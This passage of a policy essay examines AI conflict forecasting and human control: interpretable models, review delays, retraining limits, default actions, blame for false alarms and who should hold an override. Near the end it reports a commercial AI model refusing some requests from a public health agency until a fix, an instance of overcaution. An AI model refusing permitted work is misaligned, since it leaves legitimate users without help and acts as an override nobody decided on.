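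They proposed trying the approach in a few UNDP country offices. *Advancing early warning mechanisms* (Aras and Westlake, 2025) describes a pilot by UNDP and the UN mission in Afghanistan that combined expert judgment with machine learning. It reports an accuracy of 70% to 80%, but the model predicted how vulnerable areas were, not whether violence would break out. In the journal *Alternatives Humanitaires*, the organisation Data Friendly Space describes how people reviewed AI output in Myanmar and the Occupied Palestinian Territories. Its account is useful because it includes what went wrong, though an outside evaluation would be stronger evidence.

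### Building the warning system locally

Hirblinger, a researcher at the Norwegian Institute of International Affairs, argues in *Preventing climate-change related conflict* (2026) that warning systems should involve the people who will have to respond to the warnings. He would have local people help design the system, collect and interpret its data, and plan the response. He thinks sending them a finished forecast is not enough, because they are unlikely to trust a warning if they don't know how it was produced.

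One of Hirblinger's examples is a tool from the Water, Peace and Security partnership, which uses more than 80 environmental, economic and social variables to forecast conflict up to a year ahead. Its developers claimed that the first version predicted conflicts with at least ten casualties with 86% accuracy. Hirblinger warns that developers tend to set such systems to overpredict, and that the false alarms can waste scarce resources for prevention. The model also can't explain why water shortages and violence occur together in a particular place. A satellite can show that the soil is dry, but the cause of a dispute may be a government decision to build a dam or promote large farms. People who depend on the river will probably know about the dam. The partnership built a dashboard for Lake Turkana in Kenya that combines satellite data and records of past violence with local reports on water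 points.

Adding AI can slow a local response. Suppose a committee of herders used to meet as soon as there was a fight at a well. If an aid agency now expects them to wait for a forecast, they may lose a week while somebody in the capital interprets a risk score that may cover the whole country. Hirblinger expects low-tech warning systems to remain the better option for participatory work in some poor areas for now. Such a system could be as simple as a list of phone numbers.

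Hirblinger bases his case on research into earlier warning projects, not on a trial that compared local systems with remote ones. Local participation also takes time, and the most powerful residents may dominate the meetings or belong to one side of the conflict. The Danish Refugee Council's two-part trigger partly resembles his design, but the model still has to give the first signal. Hirblinger's approach suits aid and local mediation much better than force, since a government planning an air strike won't discuss it with people in nearby villages.

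### Models that mark the undecided cases

Hirblinger also objects that a risk score contains very little information. In an article for the United Nations University, Marwala recommends two methods, rough sets and fuzzy logic, that let officials trace each result to stated conditions.

Rough-set analysis compares a new case x with [x], the set of all past cases that had the same recorded conditions.

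- Violence is certain if it followed every case in [x].
- Violence is possible if it followed at least one case in [x].
- The outcome is undetermined if violence is possible but not certain.

The record contains no sign of violence if none of the matching cases was followed by it, and the method has no evidence to use if there are no matching cases.

In an invented example, a model covering five districts uses two conditions: whether there were clashes last month and whether food prices are rising fast (by 20% or more over three months).

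| District | Clashes | Prices rising fast | Matching past cases | Followed by violence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | 12 | 12 | Certain |
| B | Yes | No | 10 | 6 | Undetermined |
| C | No | Yes | 15 | 1 | Undetermined |
| D | No | No | 40 | 0 | No sign of violence |
| E | Unknown | Yes | 0 | 0 | No match |

The system should hand B, C and E to people. In B and C, the same conditions have led to different outcomes, so somebody needs to look for a difference that is missing from the data. In E, nobody has been able to report whether there were clashes.

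If the decision were about force, people would have to review A as well, because "certain" means only that violence followed all 12 matching cases. If the true rate were 80%, that would still happen about 7% of the time. B and C are both labeled "undetermined", although violence followed 60% of the cases that match B and only 7% of those that match C. An official can therefore use the label to decide which cases to review, but not to judge how likely violence is.

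Fuzzy logic replaces the yes or no with a degree of membership between 0 and 1. The modellers might decide that a price rise of 10% or less doesn't count as fast at all, that 30% or more counts fully, and that in between

membership in "rising fast" = (rise in % − 10) ÷ 20

If prices rose 19% in B and 21% in C, their memberships are 0.45 and 0.55. These numbers describe how well the label "rising fast" fits each district, not the chance of violence there. The two districts are almost alike on prices, although the table puts them on opposite sides of the line. One more percentage point would move B into the same group as A, which is a good reason for an official to look at B first.

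Modellers can then combine memberships in a rule, such as "if clashes are frequent and prices are rising fast, the risk is high". A common method takes the lower of the two values. If B has a membership of 0.8 in "frequent clashes" and 0.45 in "prices rising fast", its membership in "high risk" is 0.45. An official can see that the price value lowered the result and can dispute the choice of 10% and 30%.

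Marwala expects the best warning systems to be hybrids, in which complex models find risks across many places and interpretable ones explain them. He gives no test results, and the approach has at least two weaknesses. An interpretable model that sorts past cases by ten yes-or-no conditions has 1,024 possible combinations. Most would match one past case or none, and if the only match was violent, the model would treat violence as "certain" for that combination. The explanation may also have little to do with the alarm. If a complex model flagged a district because of news about an election, an interpretable model might give food prices as the reason.

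### Whether explanations improve decisions

An explanation can make an official more confident without making her decision better. In a thesis on AI support for high-stakes decisions, Zhang gave lay people simple tasks and AI advice. They were especially likely to rely too much on the AI when the decision was difficult and when they had used it repeatedly. Common explanations, which show the features behind a recommendation, did not effectively reduce this overreliance. A desk officer who reads a difficult forecast every month is in a similar position, although she should know much more about the subject.

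An explanation is more likely to help if the reader can check it. A reviewer who reads that the estimate rose because of nine reported attacks around one town can call someone and ask about them, but a chart showing that population accounts for 31% of the score gives her nothing similar to ask about. Officials can test whether explanations help by giving some reviewers the forecast alone and others the forecast with an explanation, and including some wrong forecasts. If both groups reject half of the wrong forecasts but the second group feels surer of its answers, the explanations have raised reviewers' confidence without helping them catch errors.

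In another brief in Erskine's report, Osonde Osoba argues that technical explanations will not settle concerns about accountability.

### Slowing the decision and the model

In his other article for the United Nations University, Marwala calls for "deliberate friction", which means adding structured checks in areas such as diplomacy, strategic planning and nuclear command. Renic similarly argues for keeping some "slack" in decisions about force. He compares a process with no spare time to supply chains that were efficient until conditions changed and then failed during the COVID-19 pandemic.

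A delay doesn't have to slow every part of the work. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of a soldier judging whether an attack would be lawful. AI could help the soldier find evidence faster without shortening the time to consider it. Similarly, if software cut a cabinet's search for evidence from three days to one, ministers could use the other two to argue about what the evidence meant. A delay could also interrupt a loop in which two countries' models escalate in response to each other.

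Delay is harmful when an adversary can exploit it. Osoba describes a hypothetical case in which inefficient review weakens deterrence by lengthening the time a state needs to respond. If an enemy expects the review to take three days, it may try to seize a border town in two. Delay is also useless if officials don't use the time to re-examine the decision, because any mistake in it will remain.

Marwala would also limit how far models can retrain without human oversight, since retraining can move a threshold without anyone deciding to move it. For example, a ministry could run a new version alongside the old one before using it. If the old version raises alarms for 12 provinces and the new one for 19, an analyst can examine what changed for the seven extra provinces. Zena Assaad and Elizabeth Williams, in their brief for Erskine's report, similarly ask governments to identify in advance the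 points in a system's life that should lead to a new risk assessment.

The drawback is that the model in use may become outdated while people review its replacement. A ministry can reduce this problem by feeding new data into the old model every week and delaying only changes to how it weighs the data. This won't help if the conflict has changed so much that the old weights no longer make sense.

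### Warnings on the screen

Erskine wants designers to make the software hard to mistake for a responsible agent by avoiding human traits, building in reminders of its limits, and including cues that the decision belongs to the user. Erskine and Miller worry in particular about language models. Their text reads as if the evidence had been weighed, so leaders may mistake a statistical output for a reasoned, even ethical, judgment and defer to it.

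A screen might show "Estimated risk: 40%. Data end on 30 April. This model missed three of the last ten outbreaks" instead of "I believe an attack is likely". These changes are easy to make, but there is little reason to expect them to help much on their own. The West Point cadets were swayed by how well the adviser had reportedly been tested, not by whether it was AI or human, which suggests that the record of missed outbreaks is the most useful part of the message.

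People also tend to stop reading a warning that appears every time. A warning on a screen is lost once somebody copies the text elsewhere, which probably happened when an analyst turned a chatbot's answer about a Chinese ship into a standard intelligence report. The warning has to stay with the finding until it reaches the person who decides.

### Finding the point where people lose control

Renic wants governments to test for "suffocation points", where people in the decision chain can no longer exercise meaningful control. He counts control as meaningful only if people can override the system when ethics require it and are still inclined to think about whether they should.

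In his brief for Erskine's report, Renic suggests using virtual reality for some of these tests. Researchers could put officials through the same crisis at different speeds and with different screens, and observe how their decisions change. Suppose ten teams each face an invented crisis in which the forecast is wrong. Eight teams notice the error when they have an hour to decide, seven when they have 20 minutes, and two when they have five. Human control breaks down somewhere between 20 minutes and five, so the government could require that officials get at least 20 minutes for any decision the system calls for.

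Testing senior officials in exercises with planted errors would provide much better evidence of human control than a rule requiring a person's signature. It would also take time that the officials may be unwilling to give. An exercise can't fully reproduce the fear of a real crisis, and it is easier to measure whether people notice a planted error than whether they are still inclined to ask if a war would be right.

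Some of the points at which people can stop the software depend on where it runs. Marwala points out that central servers allow several layers of checks, but nobody can correct software built into a missile once the missile is in flight. People therefore have to control such a system before launch.

Modern War Institute's *Designing Lethal Decisions*, which concerns targeting, argues that people who override a system in real time often have the same information as the system but far less capacity to process it. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) finds that human-in-the-loop arrangements often fail for reasons outside the person's control, and warns against making that person a scapegoat. If testing shows that hardly any reviewers can catch errors at a certain step, the government should move the review to an earlier step instead of telling reviewers to concentrate harder.

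### What happens if nobody answers

When no one responds to a system's request for a decision, the system by default holds back if it has a human in the loop and acts if it has a human on the loop.

The better default for an unanswered alarm depends on how much harm would come from acting on a false alarm or ignoring a correct one. Suppose nobody answers six of the 58 alarms in the earlier example, of which about 14% were right. If aid costs 1 unit per alarm and would avert a loss of 20 when the alarm is right, releasing it in all six cases costs 6 units and averts about 17 (6 × 14% × 20). If force had the same cost and benefit but did 50 units of harm whenever the alarm was false, using it in all six cases would avert the same 17 units but do about 258 units of harm (6 × 86% × 50).

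Holding back is also a suitable default for decisions about force because nobody can undo a strike, and an unanswered message does not legally justify one. Renic endorses Daniel Brunstetter's "presumption against escalation" for limited force. This default would build that presumption into the software and counter the bias towards action that worries Renic.

Delay is the more common problem with aid. UNDP's *Getting ahead of the crisis curve* (2026) describes the challenge as acting on data in time, now that agencies have enough of it. Families should not have to wait for aid because a manager is travelling when an alarm comes.

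A single plan can set different defaults for different actions. After 48 hours, cash could go to families already on a list unless the manager stops it, while a truck convoy would wait for her approval. The convoy could drive into the fighting or show an armed group where an agency expects an attack, so its default should be closer to the default for using force.

There are exceptions for force as well. Shooting down a rocket over one's own city may have to be automatic because people could die within a minute if it isn't stopped, but this doesn't justify an automatic strike on the country that fired it. When the system warns of a massacre, a better default is to pass the question to other officials. If a minister hasn't answered within six hours, the system could alert her deputy and then the whole cabinet, without moving any troops. This makes it harder to avoid the decision by staying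 silent.

### Why the power to stop a system is not enough

A government could adopt a sensible default and let staff override the software, yet still have nobody able to judge when to do so. Vuletić (2026), of Serbia's University of Defence, raises this objection to the usual talk of humans in the loop in *Strategic Risks of AI-Enabled Automation*. Vuletić divides control into three parts: people need the authority to override the system, responsibility has to lie with those who actually influence the decision, and the organisation has to be able to interpret and question the system's output.

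In his example, software classifies an ambiguous sensor reading as hostile movement. The classification appears on shared dashboards, and officers at several levels of command begin to plan around it. A commander may have full authority to reject it, but she has no reason to use her working override, because by then everyone around her is treating the movement as a fact and nobody has prepared another explanation.

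Vuletić asks for slower decisions where escalation is a danger, independent challenge, records that let people reconstruct a decision, training in how models fail, and clear responsibility for deploying a system and for its results. A small team could provide the independent challenge by writing the best case against every forecast above a certain risk. In Erskine's report, Yee-Kuang Heng recommends a similar "challenge function" for Australia. Such a team costs money and will sometimes argue against a correct warning. If it objects to everything, people will learn to ignore it, so a ministry should record how often its objections prove right.

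Vuletić presents his argument as conceptual and has not tested it. It is also hard to disprove, because one can blame any failure on the institution's lack of capacity for judgment. A government could make the argument more useful by turning it into questions it can answer, such as how many forecasts officials rejected last year and on what evidence. Even analysts with good judgment still need the power to override the software, for example by stopping a payment.

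Expert-led review comes closest to meeting Vuletić's objection, provided that the experts keep practising and are free to disagree. Hirblinger's design also builds the ability to interpret forecasts, but mostly in communities that don't control the money or the troops. UNDP's design builds it if the experts stay involved after training the system and somebody else can question them. Delays, interpretable models and limits on retraining all help people who can judge a forecast, but they do little for a ministry that has no such people. Renic's tests can reveal that a ministry lacks them. Interface warnings and defaults do least to meet the objection. But a default of holding back is still especially valuable for decisions about force, because it works even when the institution is not functioning properly.

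The designs also suit different levels of authority.

| Design | Where it fits on the ladder | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Expert-led review | Informs, recommends, acts after approval | Experts are scarce and lose practice |
| Experts who train the software | Informs, recommends | The same experts may miss the same things in review |
| Locally embedded warning | Informs, recommends; acts after approval for aid | Slow to build, and unsuited to force |
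| Rough sets and fuzzy logic | All levels, if undetermined and unmatched cases go to a person | Few past outbreaks to compare with |
| Deliberate delay | Acts after approval, acts unless stopped | An adversary may exploit it |
| Limits on retraining | All levels, especially acts unless stopped and acts alone | The model in use may become outdated |
| Interface warnings | Informs, recommends, acts after approval | People stop reading them |
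| Tests for loss of control | Acts after approval, acts unless stopped | Exercises lack the fear of a real crisis |
| Hold back if nobody answers | Acts after approval; suits force | Can let a massacre go ahead |
| Release if nobody answers | Acts unless stopped; suits low-risk aid | Spends money on false alarms |

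## Who answers for a wrong forecast or an ignored one

A ministry can adopt every safeguard and still act on a false alarm or ignore a correct warning. People who lost relatives or homes will then want to know who is to blame. Some philosophers think that nobody may be to blame if a learning system shaped the decision. Philosophers usually call this accountability gap a responsibility gap.

### The argument that nobody deserves the blame

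People usually deserve blame only for harm that they could foresee and had some power to prevent. If a car's brakes fail without warning, the driver could not have foreseen or prevented the crash, but the garage that serviced the brakes a week earlier might have.

With an ordinary machine, the manufacturer or the operator answers for what it does. Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that this doesn't work for a machine that learns. Its behaviour keeps changing as new data arrive, so neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict, even in principle, what it will do. Matthias thought it unrealistic to give up such machines, which leaves society with a gap in responsibility.

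1. A person deserves blame for a harm only if she could foresee it and prevent it.
2. Nobody can foresee or control what a learning system will do.
3. So there may be nobody who deserves blame when such a system causes harm.

In *Killer Robots*, Robert Sparrow (2007) applied a similar argument to war. He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. Blaming the programmers may be unfair, because they may have warned the buyer that it could attack the wrong people, and the more autonomous it is, the less they determine what it does. Nobody can punish the machine. Blaming the officers who send such weapons means that some will be "entirely responsible for actions over which they had no control". Danaher (2017), in *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*, calls this passage the classic statement of the problem. Sparrow concluded that using such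 weapons is unethical, because a just war requires that someone can justly be held responsible for the deaths.

Sparrow's argument applies most directly to systems that act alone or act unless stopped. The aircraft he describes chooses a target and fires, whereas a conflict forecast normally reaches several people before any troops move. Matthias's argument applies more widely. If developers retune a model every week, an official who relies on it may not know how it will respond to next week's data.

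### Why choosing to rely on a system matters

The main reply is that the people who choose to deploy and rely on a system remain responsible for what follows, even if they couldn't foresee the exact error. Someone who lets a dog with a history of biting run loose can't predict whom it will bite, but she knows it may bite somebody and could have kept it on a lead. Admiral Hyman Rickover made a similar point about responsibility when he told the US Congress in 1961: "You may delegate it, but it is still with you." DKI APCSS's chapter on responsibility opens with this quote.

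*Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article on American negligence law, rejects the excuse that a harm was unforeseeable because an AI agent caused it in a new or obscure way. The article concerns personal injury, not war, but a company whose forecast went wrong could make the same excuse. Schulzke's *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* answers Sparrow by pointing to the military chain of command, which already divides responsibility among the people who set policy, give orders and carry them out.

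These replies weaken the second step of the argument. Nobody has full control over a learning system, but people often have enough control to prevent the harm, for example by testing the system or refusing to connect it to weapons.

The replies don't cover every case. Suppose a government tests a system thoroughly, uses it only for its intended purpose and is then unlucky. Blaming the minister for the outcome would be as unfair as blaming a careful surgeon whose patient dies of a rare reaction. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) distinguish four responsibility gaps: blame, moral accountability, public accountability and the active duty to prevent harm. A minister who deserves no blame may still owe the victims and the public an explanation, and should try to prevent a repeat.

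Mainz, Munch and Bjerring even see some reason to welcome responsibility gaps, since being responsible for wrongdoing can be bad for a person. An officer who approves a strike that kills a family may carry the guilt for life. They present this as one reason among others. It is a weak reason in decisions about war, because the people a war might harm need its leaders to feel responsible more than the leaders need a clear conscience.

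### A false alarm that sends troops

Suppose a defence ministry uses a model that forecasts raids by armed groups. In June the model's estimated chance of a raid on a border town within 30 days jumps from 9% to 34%. Under the ministry's rules, any forecast above 30% goes to the minister with a proposal to deploy troops. She approves it, and 400 soldiers cross into the neighbouring country without its consent to hold a road junction. They exchange fire with that country's border police, and nine people die.

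No group had planned a raid. The data provider had added a second network of local reporters, and both networks had reported the same 14 attacks, so the provider counted them twice. With the correct count, the estimate would have been 12%.

| Person | What they knew | What they could have changed |
|---|---|---|
| Data provider | Two networks now covered the same district | Checked for duplicates before releasing the data |
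| Modeller | Sudden jumps in reported attacks had caused false alarms before | Held back any estimate that more than doubled until someone checked the data |
| Threshold-setter | The ministry first chose 30% for moving medical supplies | Set a higher threshold for troops |
| Analyst | The whole rise came from one district, where police had noticed nothing unusual | Called the provider, or put her doubts in the brief |
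| Minister | The estimate was 34%, and the neighbour had not consented | Asked what had changed, or kept the troops on her own side of the border |

The example has too many responsible people rather than too few, because any of the five could have prevented the deaths without understanding how the model works internally. The modeller couldn't have predicted that 14 duplicates would add 22 percentage points to the estimate, but knew that bad data could cause a large jump.

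Each also has an excuse. The provider may not have known any customer would use the data to send troops. The modeller mentioned the false alarms in a technical note, and the threshold-setter's successor never learned what the 30% was for. The analyst had four hours, and the minister received a single page. These excuses reduce each one's blame but don't remove it.

The minister probably deserves the most blame. She didn't know about the duplicates, but even with a perfectly calibrated estimate of 34%, no raid will follow in about two cases out of three, so she can't reasonably claim that this false alarm was unforeseeable. She also knew that she was sending soldiers into another country without permission.

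The gap is more plausible if the example changes. Suppose the data were sound, the ministry had set a 90% threshold for sending troops, and the analyst had checked the estimate against other sources. The model had performed well for years, but a routine update made it badly overconfident in a way no reasonable test would have revealed. Perhaps nobody would deserve blame for the deaths. Removing the analyst and the minister from the process would make such cases more common, because fewer people would have a chance to stop an error.

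### Why the analyst may take the blame

An inquiry into the June deployment might blame the analyst because her name is on the brief, she was the last person who could easily have checked the data, and she is junior. Madeleine Elish, an anthropologist, calls someone in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. According to Elish, the nearest human operator can similarly absorb the blame for a failure, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

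One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots put the aircraft into a stall. They made serious mistakes, but automation had also left them with little practice flying by hand at high altitude, and it returned control to them suddenly in a confusing situation.

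The analyst also made a mistake by leaving her doubts out of the brief. How much blame she deserves depends on how much time she had, whether she could reach the provider, and what would have happened to her if she had objected. If the ministry gave her 40 alarms to review that afternoon, whoever designed the job deserves most of the blame.

An article on AIhub, a website about AI research, describes how explaining a failure by the system's "autonomous nature" draws attention away from human decisions about training, permissions and deployment. It attributes the lack of accountability to three things: no single person controls the whole chain of causes, the system acts faster than people can intervene, and the law does not fit this kind of failure. In the June deployment, everyone involved had hours or longer to act, so speed played no part, but the long chain of causes let each of them point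 to somebody else.

Written guidance can also pass responsibility along the chain. In *Decentred dereliction in digital international relations*, Hirblinger, Hoffmann and Lidén (2025) write of a "cascading of moral responsibility" in connection with ethical guidance on digital tools for peace work. If the provider's terms require customers to verify all data and the ministry's handbook requires analysts to "use judgment", the analyst has to catch errors that neither organisation has given her the means to find.

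### When the state answers

International law can hold a state responsible for an intervention without first finding an individual guilty, because the soldiers and the decision to send them were the state's. The distinction between human, institutional and "synthetic" moral agents in *AI and the future of IR* (Erskine, 2024) offers a philosophical basis for this. A state is an institution that can deliberate, apologise and pay compensation, while current software can't take responsibility for anything.

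Ashley Deeks considers what happens when AI causes a state to use force by mistake. The system might be badly trained, another state might have tampered with its data, or two systems might interact in a way that nobody intended. In her brief for Erskine's policy report, she concludes that such a use of force will probably be unlawful unless one of two conditions applies:

- The state made an honest and objectively reasonable mistake.
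- Another recognised legal excuse applies, which lawyers call a "circumstance precluding wrongfulness".

A mistake is honest if the government really believed it had to defend itself, and objectively reasonable if a careful government with the same information would have believed so too. One legal excuse is force majeure, an event beyond the state's control that makes it impossible to obey the law. A state can't use this excuse if it helped cause the event or accepted the risk of it, so the excuse is doubtful for a government that chose to use a system known to be unpredictable.

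Erskine and Miller describe three scenarios that Deeks uses to test these rules. In the scenario about a flawed system, a state's armed underwater vehicles mistake two passing warships for attackers and sink them. The mistake might be excusable if the state had tested the vehicles carefully. Deeks would ask for more than ordinary testing, including attempts to hack the system and trials against another state's software.

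Much of this is unsettled, including whether a reasonable mistake excuses an unlawful use of force. On a strict reading of the UN Charter, a state may use force in self-defence only if an armed attack really occurs. But after the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, the United States suggested that it might not be legally responsible if it had mistakenly believed it was under attack, and several other governments seemed to agree. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay the victims' families $61.8 million without admitting legal liability, and no court decided whether shooting down the airliner had been lawful.

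The June deployment would probably be unlawful for a simpler reason. A mistake can excuse the use of force only if the force would have been lawful had the mistaken belief been true. Even if the 34% estimate had been sound, a one-in-three chance of a raid within a month is not an armed attack, and it is hardly an imminent one. No court appears to have ruled on this, so the conclusion is an inference from the general rules. If it is right, honest mistake will rarely excuse a state that goes to war on a conflict forecast, because even a correct forecast would not have justified the war.

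State responsibility only partly closes the accountability gap. The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, can hear a case only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction. Any compensation comes from taxpayers, most of whom had no part in the decision, while the minister may lose nothing. Deeks proposes measures that would make individual roles easier to trace, such as open reviews after an error and contracts that give the ministry a clear view of a supplier's data and training. Under such a contract, the ministry could have required the supplier to report any new data source.

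Investigators may also lack the kind of records that Britain's Iraq inquiry had. According to Erskine and Miller, Sarah Logan proposes borrowing from the rules of evidence in international criminal law, which would let investigators apportion accountability without complete records or certainty. In the June case, they might use the brief, the minister's questions and the troops' orders to infer what she knew, even if nobody could reconstruct why the model produced 34%.

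### Naming someone to answer for the software

Mitja Sienknecht, a researcher at the European University Viadrina, proposes to deal with the gap in advance through "proxy responsibility". *Institutionalizing proxy responsibility* defines this as an actor taking responsibility for decisions made by another actor or artificial agent that can't bear responsibility itself. Sienknecht argues that nobody is otherwise responsible because the systems are opaque and because so many people contribute that no single person can answer for the result. Philosophers call the second reason "the problem of many hands".

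A ministry could name an official to answer for the raid model's forecasts as if they were her own advice, much as a parent pays for a window her child broke. Because the official knows this before anything goes wrong, she has a strong reason to ask about duplicates and to object when somebody reuses a threshold for a new purpose.

Sienknecht (2024) argues that the more autonomy software has, the denser the web of proxy responsibility around it must be. For a model that only informs, one named official might be enough. A system that could order a deployment unless someone stopped it might also need people to answer for its data, its thresholds and every change to the model. Sienknecht would still ban fully autonomous weapons, and she proposes an advisory AI oversight body so that these responsibilities can be assigned to individuals.

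NATO's principles for military AI include the words "clear human responsibility shall apply", according to The Cove, an Australian Army website, but this general promise doesn't identify who is responsible.

Sparrow's objection still applies because the named official may have to answer for something she couldn't control. Her consent makes this fairer, but only if she can examine the system and refuse to let the ministry use it. Without those powers, she is a "moral crumple zone", absorbing blame for a system she doesn't control. Sienknecht concedes in the abstract of *Proxy Responsibility for AI-based Decisions in the Resort-to-Force* (2025) that "a substitute is never as good as the original".

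Proxy responsibility may also make others feel less responsible. If one official answers for the model, the minister may feel that she no longer has to. That would encourage leaders to use AI to let themselves "off the moral hook", as Erskine and Miller fear. The ministry should therefore make clear that the official answers for the forecast and the minister answers for the decision to send troops.

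### When a government ignores a warning

A government can also do great harm by ignoring a forecast that turns out to be right. The clearest legal duty to act on a warning concerns genocide, and it comes from a case about a massacre that long predates modern forecasting systems.

In July 1995 Bosnian Serb forces killed more than 7,000 Muslim men and boys from Srebrenica. The International Court of Justice ruled in *Bosnia v. Serbia* (2007) that Serbia had not committed this genocide but had failed in its duty to prevent it. That duty begins when a state learns, or should normally have learned, of a serious risk of genocide. The state must use the means reasonably available to it, and the Court expects more of states with greater influence over the likely killers. Serbia had unusually strong influence because it had armed and funded the Bosnian Serb forces.

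Under the judgment, a state must try to prevent genocide but doesn't have to succeed, and it breaches this duty only if genocide takes place. It must stay within international law while it tries, so the duty does not create a new right to invade.

The law described so far is settled, at least as the Court reads the Genocide Convention. No international court appears to have decided whether a high forecast could count as notice of a serious risk. The Court found that Serbia's leaders could hardly have been unaware of the danger once the Bosnian Serb forces decided to take Srebrenica. It relied on evidence of what those leaders knew about people they worked with closely, not on statistics.

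A forecast alone would probably not be enough. Most systems predict battle deaths, which can be high in a war without genocide. Genocide requires an intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group, and current models don't measure intent. The Court also gave no figure for a "serious" risk, so it is unclear whether a probability of 5% or 50% would qualify.

A forecast could matter much more when combined with other evidence. Suppose a model puts the risk of mass killing in a province at 14%, and a diplomat then reports that a militia is drawing up lists of families from one ethnic group. If such lists are ten times as likely when a massacre is planned as when none is, the risk rises to about 62%. A government that had both the forecast and the report would struggle to argue that it had no notice.

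The words "should normally have learned" may also create a duty to look further. If a public forecast shows a sharp rise and a ministry has staff who follow the country, a court could reasonably expect them to ask the embassy what is happening. Cancelling the ministry's subscription to the forecasts would be a poor defence. This reasoning is weaker if the state is small, with little influence and no embassy in the country, and weaker still if the forecasting system raises many false alarms.

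Even if a forecast counted as notice, it would not require a drastic response. A government could warn the province's leaders that it is watching, press for monitors or threaten lawful sanctions. These steps do relatively little harm if the forecast is wrong, so the threshold for taking them can be low.

It is harder to prove what harm resulted from ignoring a warning. In the Bosnian case, the Court refused to order financial compensation because nobody had shown with enough certainty that Serbia could have averted the genocide by acting. A state that ignored a forecast could make the same argument and might owe no compensation even if it lost the case.

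Filler argues in a chapter for DKI APCSS that refusing to use helpful AI can itself be a moral failure, and not only in cases of genocide. The argument is convincing if the system has a good record and the government has nothing better. It doesn't justify a minister following a weak forecast because she is afraid to ignore it.

### What officials risk by following or refusing

An official can blame the model if she acts on a false alarm, but not if she rejects a correct warning. This difference could affect her decisions more than any theory of responsibility does.

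Let p be the chance that an alarm is right. Let a be the damage to her career if she rejects a correct alarm, and b the damage if she follows a false one. Following the alarm is safer for her when p × a is greater than (1 − p) × b, which means when

p > b ÷ (a + b)

If rejecting a correct alarm would damage her career ten times as much as following a false one, she is safer following any alarm with more than a 9% chance of being right, including one with a 14% chance. That may be a good outcome for aid. But the earlier calculation gave a threshold of 73% for force that does great harm when the alarm is false, so she would be approving force on far too little evidence.

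A head of government may have the opposite incentives. Soldiers' deaths in an unnecessary intervention can end a political career, while voters may hardly notice a massacre abroad that the government might have prevented. If following a false alarm would damage her career five times as much as ignoring a correct one, ignoring an alarm is safer for her unless it is more than 83% likely to be right.

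A written warning doesn't always lead to consequences for the officials who fail to act on it. In January 1994 General Roméo Dallaire, who commanded the UN peacekeepers in Rwanda, told UN headquarters that an informant feared a plan to exterminate Tutsi. Headquarters refused to let him seize the weapons the informant had described, and the genocide began that April. Kofi Annan, who ran the peacekeeping department at the time, still became UN Secretary-General in 1997. An independent inquiry later criticised the whole organisation.

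Software makes warnings easier to find afterwards, but it doesn't necessarily make the decisions about them easier to judge. Erskine and Jenny Davis point out in Erskine's report that an organisation can cite a model's recorded output as the deciding factor in what it did or failed to do, even though hardly anyone can explain how the model produced it. Filler similarly distinguishes traceability from accountability. A log might show that the analyst opened the raid forecast at 2:05 p.m., but not whether she had the authority to hold it back or why the minister believed it.

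Küsters and Conradie (2026) argue in *How to Prevent the "Guernica of AI"* that military targeting has a related problem, where human oversight often meets the formal requirement but incentives and political resistance to accountability undermine it.

Judging officials only by outcomes would teach even good reviewers never to reject an alarm. A reviewer who rejects 20 alarms, each with a 14% chance of being right, has about a 95% chance of being wrong at least once if the cases are independent. If all 20 were proposals to use force, rejecting them was still the right decision. Her superiors should therefore ask what she knew at the time and whether she gave sensible reasons.

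A ministry could partly correct the imbalance by requiring a short written reason for following an alarm as well as for refusing one. The minister in the June example would have had to explain why a 34% chance of a raid justified crossing a border, and might have been unable to. The penalties should also depend on the action. To match the 5% threshold for cheap aid, ignoring a correct alarm should harm an official's career about 19 times as much as following a false one. For force with a threshold of 73%, following a false alarm should harm her career nearly three times as much as ignoring a correct one. No ministry can set penalties this precisely, but many could stop treating approval as the safe choice when the proposal is to send troops.

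## Who should hold the override

A ministry that wants officials to feel free to refuse a forecast must also decide which officials can do so. Those with a public mandate are rarely the people who know most about a forecast, and they often see only a one-page summary of it. An override is also of little use if someone else controls which cases reach the person who holds it.

### Control before the alarm

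Suppose an aid coordinator must approve every payment from a conflict fund. The software proposes a payment when a province's estimated risk reaches 14%, and ten provinces qualify in a typical month. Then the supplier retrains the model, and every estimate falls by a quarter. Five of the ten provinces had estimates between 14% and 18%, which are now between 10.5% and 13.5%, so they drop off her list without anyone having decided against helping them. She can still refuse any payment the software proposes, but she no longer sees half the cases.

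The fund's managers could weaken her control in the opposite way by lowering the threshold to 3%. If 120 provinces then qualified and she had 160 working hours that month, her time for each would fall from 16 hours to 80 minutes. She would probably start approving them in batches.

The officials who answer for an intervention should set the threshold, but they shouldn't be able to edit the estimates, because a minister who wanted a war could change the forecast to justify it. Developers should control how the model learns, but they should be able to release a new version only after the person who holds the override has seen which cases it adds and removes. The coordinator also needs the power to pay when there is no alarm. Otherwise she can't help the five missing provinces, even if she notices them.

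A government's control over updates depends on where the model runs. A ministry that reads a public forecast gets each new version when the developers release it, while one that runs its own copy can keep the old version. The US military runs its own copy of Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic can't alter a model or shut it down once it is on the military's systems. A new version goes into use only after the military and outside cloud companies have tested it.

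A supplier that can't change the deployed model has still shaped its behavior through training. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, until Anthropic and its partners arranged a fix. A similar refusal during a crisis would act as an override, even though nobody at the company had made a decision about that case.

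### Eight possible holders

| Holder | Information | Speed | Incentives | Legitimacy | Power now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst | Knows the data and often the country | Minutes to days | Approving is often safer for her career | Weak; nobody elected her | Writes the brief; may be able to delay it |
| Commander or minister | Sees secret intelligence, but often only a summary of the forecast | Minutes to days | May want to look decisive or avoid casualties | Strong for an elected minister, borrowed for a commander | Orders or refuses the action |
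| Legislature | Little before the event | Days to weeks | Party loyalty; fear of blame | Strong in a democracy | Budgets; in some countries, approval of troop deployments |
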